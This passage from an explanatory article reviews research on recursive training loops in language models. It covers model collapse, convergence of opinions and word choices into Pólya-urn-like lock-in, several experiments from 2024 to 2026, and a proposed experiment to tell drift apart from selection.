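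In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone takes a new, noisy measurement at each step. The AI combines people's stated beliefs, each with weight λ₁, and people add the AI's answer to their own evidence with weight λ₂. People treat this answer as independent information, although it already includes their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

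The outcome depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If it is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges to the truth with probability 1. If it is greater than 1, the probability of reaching the truth is zero. With 100 people, the product crosses this threshold when both weights exceed 0.1. In numerical tests with 15 runs at each value, the group found the truth at a product of 0.9 and settled on a false value in every run at 1.1.

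Above the threshold, confidence from recycled beliefs grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so the errors in the first few measurements keep their weight for ever. Early chance therefore has a stronger effect than in a Pólya urn with human inflow, where even heavy copying only delays the return to p. The difference comes from double counting, because people can become surer of their own belief when an apparent authority repeats it to them, whereas copying a word does not make anyone surer of it.

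Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so the threshold may be harder to cross with millions of users than it looks. They also mention forces outside the model, such as fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on human opinion.

They then simulated the loop in natural language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and an authority they consulted. The authority could see everyone's opinion and announced a summary, and the simulated people revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. On all four topics, including population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions converged near one extreme of the scale. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started in two opposing clusters and converged at about 0.9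 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 200 rounds.

The convergence recurred in eight runs and with different starting opinions. This supports the claim that such a loop reduces variety, but not necessarily that early chance determines which opinion prevails. Since the same model played every part, its leanings could have moved the group to one side. If reruns of a single topic ended at opposite extremes, that would suggest chance instead.

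Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, which covers 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. Their main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

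Diversity on these subjects fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. Diversity across all concepts together fell in both groups. The researchers suggest that users may have learned to use the models' versatility, which would work against lock-in.

They also tested whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model, assuming that OpenAI had trained the new version on more recent human data. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test. The result for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update was weak or reversed on several other measures. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

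Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that another change at the same time could have caused these drops. A new version may also attract different questions because it handles some requests better, without changing anyone's beliefs. The researchers propose a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for some users and not for others. The experiment could measure c directly if it also recorded what those users later wrote without the chatbot.

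## What repeated-training experiments show

Researchers can run the training loop on a small scale, although they cannot rerun the web itself. To detect the random limit of a Pólya urn, they would need to run the loop many times from the same starting corpus and measure one form's share of the text in each run. If the urn model holds, the spread in that share across runs should grow at first and then level off. Most experiments instead report average loss, which measures how badly a model predicts real text and cannot reveal such a limit.

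Suppose people use a form 30 per cent of the time, and two reruns settle at 20 and 40 per cent. The loss on that choice rises by about 0.03 in the first rerun and 0.02 in the second, so the two look almost equally good by that measure. If the choice comes up once in a thousand tokens, the average loss per token rises by less than 0.00003 in either rerun.

Averaging the extra loss over many reruns doesn't show whether it came from lock-in or from a bias that affects every rerun. The average loss is roughly proportional to the variance between reruns plus the squared distance of their average share from the human share. Lock-in increases the variance and the bias increases the distance, so either can produce the same average loss.

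### Replacing old text and keeping it

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took OPT-125m, a small Meta model already trained on a large corpus, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of every 64-token passage, and these continuations became the next model's training data. They repeated this for nine generations, with five runs in each of two settings.

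Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was 34 after training on the real articles (lower is better). It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained only on model text, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data. By the ninth generation without original data, the model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

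These results agree with the predictions of extinction under replacement and of anchoring by human text, but they are weak evidence for either. The runs with original data also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the effect of the original data can't be separated from the effect of longer training. The models also generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the best one at the end. Beam search involves no random draw, and it favours leading forms much as a very low temperature does. The five runs could have shown how much a wording's share varies from run to run, but the researchers compared them by perplexity instead.

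Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested their theory about accumulation on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They started with TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each generation, they trained a new model from scratch and had it write a dataset of the same size. The loss on real test stories rose when each new dataset replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when they kept all the data. As their theory predicted, replacement still did harm when they enlarged each new dataset to match the accumulated pool.

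This result supports the urn over extinction, since the urn also predicts a bounded error. But the loss also stayed level or fell at a temperature of 0.3, where the urn's conditions fail badly. At that temperature, a form used in 60 per cent of passages with similar contexts would appear in 79 per cent of the model's output for those contexts, and in 70 per cent of the pool after one generation. The models trained for more steps as the pool grew, which may have hidden the effect of such shifts on the loss.

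An average can miss the loss of rare features. In an experiment with pictures of faces where all data was kept, the models still generated varied faces, but these no longer seemed to include glasses or other accessories. A rare feature can therefore disappear from a model's output while it remains in the training data.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for ten generations on HelpSteer2, a set of instructions and answers, with about 12,500 new examples each time. Loss on real data again rose when the new examples replaced the earlier ones, but not when they were added to them.

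The experiments also included an intermediate setup, in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. The loss rose faster than under accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually leveled off. The urn model predicts a plateau in this case too.

### Adding human text

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained each generation's model on 4,000 posts from a growing pool. They then added 4,000 new posts to the pool, some written by the model and the rest by people. They ran this for 20 generations with five random seeds, using models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters.

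On a large set of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when models wrote a sixteenth of each batch. The losses grew with the synthetic fraction until it reached a half, and then levelled off. The losses also varied between datasets, so Kovač and colleagues looked for the properties of the data that affected them. They split four datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran the loop on each cluster with two synthetic fractions. Clusters with more varied wording tended to deteriorate more, while those with better writing or more varied meaning tended to deteriorate less.

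That makes 1,600 chains, which would have been enough to detect a Pólya limit if they had all started from the same text. But each cluster had its own starting text, so differences between the chains reflect both chance and differences in the data.

In models trained on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter together, the properties of one source rarely affected what happened to text in the style of another. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant effects were between sources. A form's share on Reddit may therefore change independently of its share on Wikipedia, even if one model writes for both, so an experiment should measure shares separately for each kind of text.

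Kovač and colleagues came closest to tracking a variant share in an experiment with tweets by United States senators. They prepared five mixtures of tweets, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and had a larger model rate the political lean of the generated tweets. Neutral tweets became more common, and extreme ones on both sides became rarer. Strongly partisan mixtures became more moderate, moderately left-wing ones moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones ended slightly left of centre.

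This pattern suggests that the mixtures were pulled towards a point a little left of centre and that the human text limited how far each one moved. It fits selection combined with human inflow better than an urn, in which the average lean across reruns would have stayed where it began. The published averages do not show how much the five runs of each mixture differed.

*FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages of training for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which each have about a billion parameters. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added one new portion of human text, so the human share fell from 100 per cent to 50, 33, 25, 20 and finally about 15.

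The Llama model's score on a grammar test fell from 75 to 63 per cent, and its score on a common-sense test fell from 59 to 46 per cent. Token frequencies in the generated text also moved steadily away from those in the original. If the models had copied in proportion, there would have been no harm on average. The rewritten text would have kept each form's share, and by the sixth stage that share would have equalled its average over the six human portions.

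The researchers slowed this movement by changing the training rule so that a model ignored any token it already predicted with more than 90 per cent probability. There would be little reason to expect this change to work if sampling error were the only cause, so the result suggests that the models concentrated on wording that was already likely, which supports selection. But a total over all tokens cannot show whether the same words would gain in every rerun.

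### Models that learn from each other

In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) gave one model a private set of science questions and another a private set of mathematics problems. In each generation, both models trained on a mixture of their original data and text the two had written. The experiments used models with 350 million to 3 billion parameters and ran for 8 to 15 generations.

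When half of the training data was synthetic, the mathematics version of Llama 3.2 1B improved on science questions, with its loss falling from 3.7 to 3.0. Its loss on mathematics barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3. When all of the data was synthetic, its loss on mathematics rose to 1.9. Original text therefore limited the decline in mathematics, and each model also learned from data that only the other had seen.

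The exchange also made the models more alike. The similarity of their answers to science questions, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was synthetic, but fell to 0.70 without any exchange. Models that share a pool may therefore become equivalent to fewer independent sources of text than they were at the start. Vu and colleagues did not report repeat runs, so the experiment cannot show whether the shared style would differ between reruns.

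Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, proved that errors in a network of models stay under control if every model learns, directly or through others, from a stable source. That source can be natural data or a model that never retrains. The condition therefore prevents collapse but not lock-in, because a model that never retrains could keep all the others near whatever values its own training produced.

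### How one phrase took over

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, contains the most detailed record of a single wording. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a new copy of the original model trained on 2,100 of the results. Text from earlier generations was discarded.

Their main finding concerns the sampling software, vLLM. At each step, it draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a user sets one random seed for a whole batch, every text in it gets the same random numbers at the same step. A token with a low number then appears at the same position in many unrelated texts. Reusing the seed in the next generation favors the same tokens again.

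When all texts were generated with the same random seed, the fraction of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations of StableLM-2-1.6B. In four chains run this way, a single phrase ended up in at least 99 per cent of the texts. When each text had its own seed, the fraction of distinct sequences stayed above 0.99 for the same model.

The repeated random numbers gave the same phrase an advantage every time, as a constant preference would, so its apparent rapid fixation isn't drift. A different random seed would favour other phrases. An experimenter who used the same seed in every rerun could therefore see the same phrase win each time and wrongly conclude that it had some merit.

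When all the texts in a generation share a random seed, and the seed changes each generation, the result is closer to drift in large steps. In Liu and Han's simplified model, a batch of 2,100 such texts is equivalent to only about two independent draws for a rare token. They followed three chains with this kind of seed for eight generations. In one chain, the phrase "British Army Chief General" appeared in the fourth generation and reached 15 per cent of the texts by the eighth. In another, a phrase jumped to 30 per cent in the eighth generation. In the third chain, no phrase was above 8 per cent in the final generation. Chance would produce paths like these, but there was only one chain for each model.

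Liu and Han also measured something close to an urn function. In one experiment, they gave the shared random seed to only some of the texts and measured how often a spreading phrase appeared in the others. While the phrase was rare, its rate in those other texts was far below its share of the pool. When it reached about 15 per cent of the pool, its rate was half to three quarters of that share, so the models were still not drawing in proportion.

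A likely reason is that each generation started from a new copy of the original model, which had learned from a huge corpus where the phrase was very rare. When people almost never use a phrase, a model that copies it at half to three quarters of its share has the same effect as a human inflow of 25 to 50 per cent. Kovač and colleagues also started from original models in every generation. In such experiments, the original model pulls shares back towards those in its own training corpus even when all the new text is synthetic. The results therefore understate how far a share could wander in a loop where models learn only from the corpus. Training from scratch, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

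Shared random numbers also affected at least one earlier dataset. Liu and Han found that Kazdan and colleagues had generated text from batches of 64 identical empty prompts, with one random seed per batch. In one generation of the released Gemma 2 27B data, three quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. The data therefore contain far fewer independent draws than rows, though Liu and Han do not say that this changes the earlier conclusions about loss.

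The table compares the main language-model experiments.

| Study | Models | Generations | Treatment of old and human text | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT-125m | 9 | Old text replaced; no original data or 10 per cent of it | Perplexity |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 9 to 125 million parameters | Up to 10 | Old text replaced or kept | Loss |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters | 10 | Old text replaced, kept or sampled | Loss |
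| Kovač and colleagues | 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | 20 | Growing pool with new human text | Quality, diversity, political lean |
| Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | 6 | Old text rewritten; human fraction falls to 15 per cent | Test scores, token frequencies |
| Vu and colleagues | 350 million to 3 billion parameters | 8 to 15 | Original data reused at a fixed weight | Loss, similarity of outputs |
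| Liu and Han | 1 to 4 billion parameters | 3 to 8 | Old text replaced | Distinct phrases, share of single phrases |

### The variances that are known

The clearest results on the spread between reruns concern simpler models. Kazdan and colleagues studied a bell curve that a program repeatedly fits to all the data so far, adding n new values from the curve each time. They proved that the expected squared distance between the fitted average and the true one approaches

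σ²[1 − sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)],

where σ² is the variance of the original data. The fitted average has no trend, so this is also the variance between reruns that each begin with a new random seed corpus. With n = 100, the standard deviation between reruns levels off at about 0.128σ, compared with 0.1σ from the choice of the first 100 values alone. In simulations of 100 generations, the squared distance quickly reached a plateau when old data stayed in the pool, but kept growing when new data replaced it. This is the spread a Pólya urn predicts, though for an average and not for a wording.

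Vu and colleagues derived the variance between reruns that start from the same data, for models that predict a number as a weighted sum of inputs. If the model has a single weight to learn, and each generation gives a fraction α of the influence to new synthetic data and the rest to the original data, the variance settles at α²/(1 − α²) times the sampling variance of one synthetic batch, or a third of it when α = 0.5.

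So a spread between reruns that grows and then levels off is not enough to identify an urn. Each rerun in this example keeps moving, and its value in one generation is almost no help in predicting its value ten generations later. In an urn, each rerun stays close to the value it has reached. A test therefore has to follow individual reruns as well as measure the spread between them.

For language models, published comparisons rarely use more than a handful of runs. Shumailov and colleagues and Kovač and colleagues each used five, and Liu and Han mostly used one. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation of a single share is typically off by about a third. Benati and colleagues made a hundred runs with a small network and 30 symbols, which shows that larger numbers are feasible, but those runs tested drift under replacement.

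### The parallel-worlds music experiment

Sociologists have run this kind of test on people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited more than 14,000 website visitors to listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", which all began with no downloads, and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

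The same song did better in some worlds than in others, so early downloads had affected later ones. Popularity was also more unequal than among visitors who could not see the counts. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which made the counts more conspicuous. Still, the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well.

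The choices of independent listeners measure a song's appeal, and differences in its success between worlds show the effect of luck. In a similar test of text, each rerun of the training loop would be a world, each wording would be a song, and new human text would replace the independent listeners.

### An experiment that could decide

A researcher could plant a hundred pairs of interchangeable words in a corpus such as TinyStories. In each pair, one word would replace the other in exactly 30 per cent of places, chosen at random, so that context gave no clue to which word came next. The researcher would then run the loop of training and sampling 20 times from this corpus. In each generation, the researcher would train a new model from scratch and sample from it at a temperature of 1. Each run would need its own initial weights and document order, and each generated text would need its own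 random seed.

The next table gives the predicted results for a word that starts at 30 per cent, which is also its share in any new human text. All batches are very large and equal in size, and model-written documents in the same batch have a correlation of 0.1. In the last row, readers who compare two drafts, one with each word, choose the planted word 60 per cent of the time. The spread is the standard deviation of the word's share across reruns, in percentage points. The final column gives the correlation between the reruns' shares at generation 10 and their shares at generation 20.

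| Conditions | Average share at generation 10 | Spread at generation 1 | Spread at generation 10 | Spread at generation 20 | Correlation, generations 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old text kept, no human text | 30 per cent | 7 | 11 | 11 | 0.97 |
| Old text replaced, no human text | 30 per cent | 14 | 37 | 43 | 0.86 |
| Old text kept, people write half | 30 per cent | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Old text replaced, people write half | 30 per cent | 7 | 8 | 8 | about 0 |
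| Old text kept, readers prefer the word | 39 per cent | 8 | 12 | 13 | 0.97 |

The first row shows the random mixture of a Pólya urn, in which the reruns spread apart and then each settles at its own level. In the second row, they keep separating until they reach fixation. With human text and accumulation, the spread slowly shrinks as every rerun returns to 30 per cent. With human text and replacement, the spread levels off as it does in an urn, but individual reruns keep moving within it.

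Selection is harder to recognise in the short run, because its results vary across reruns much as the urn's do. However, the preferred word's average share rises by nine points in ten generations under selection, whereas it is expected to stay constant under the urn model. Given enough time, the preferred word comes to dominate in every rerun.

The urn also predicts, without any fitting, that the spread should level off at about 1.6 times its value after the first generation if old text is kept and batches are equal, whether documents are independent or slightly correlated. A ratio well above 1.6 would suggest that something, such as a low effective temperature, amplifies early differences, and one well below it would suggest a hidden anchor.

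The researcher could distinguish the effect of low temperature from a preference for particular words by swapping the common and rare words in some pairs and starting others with each word at 50 per cent. At low temperature, each word in an evenly started pair would win in some of the reruns.

With 20 reruns, the estimated spread for one pair would be uncertain by about 16 per cent. Pooling a hundred pairs would reduce this to less than 2 per cent if the errors for different pairs were unrelated. But the errors might be related because one model writes all the pairs, so extra reruns would help more than extra pairs.

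Twenty reruns of 20 generations would require training 400 models. With 9 million parameters per model and batches the size of TinyStories, training all 400 would take about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 300 hours on one high-end graphics processor at a tenth of its peak speed. Computing time is therefore not the obstacle, since Kovač and colleagues used about 10,000 processor-hours for their whole project.

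Nobody could train a very large model 400 times, but even one generation would be informative. If a developer trained 20 copies on the same corpus and measured how often each used the planted words, the differences between copies would give the correlation within a batch. That correlation would determine the urn's prediction for all later generations, which a few longer runs could check.
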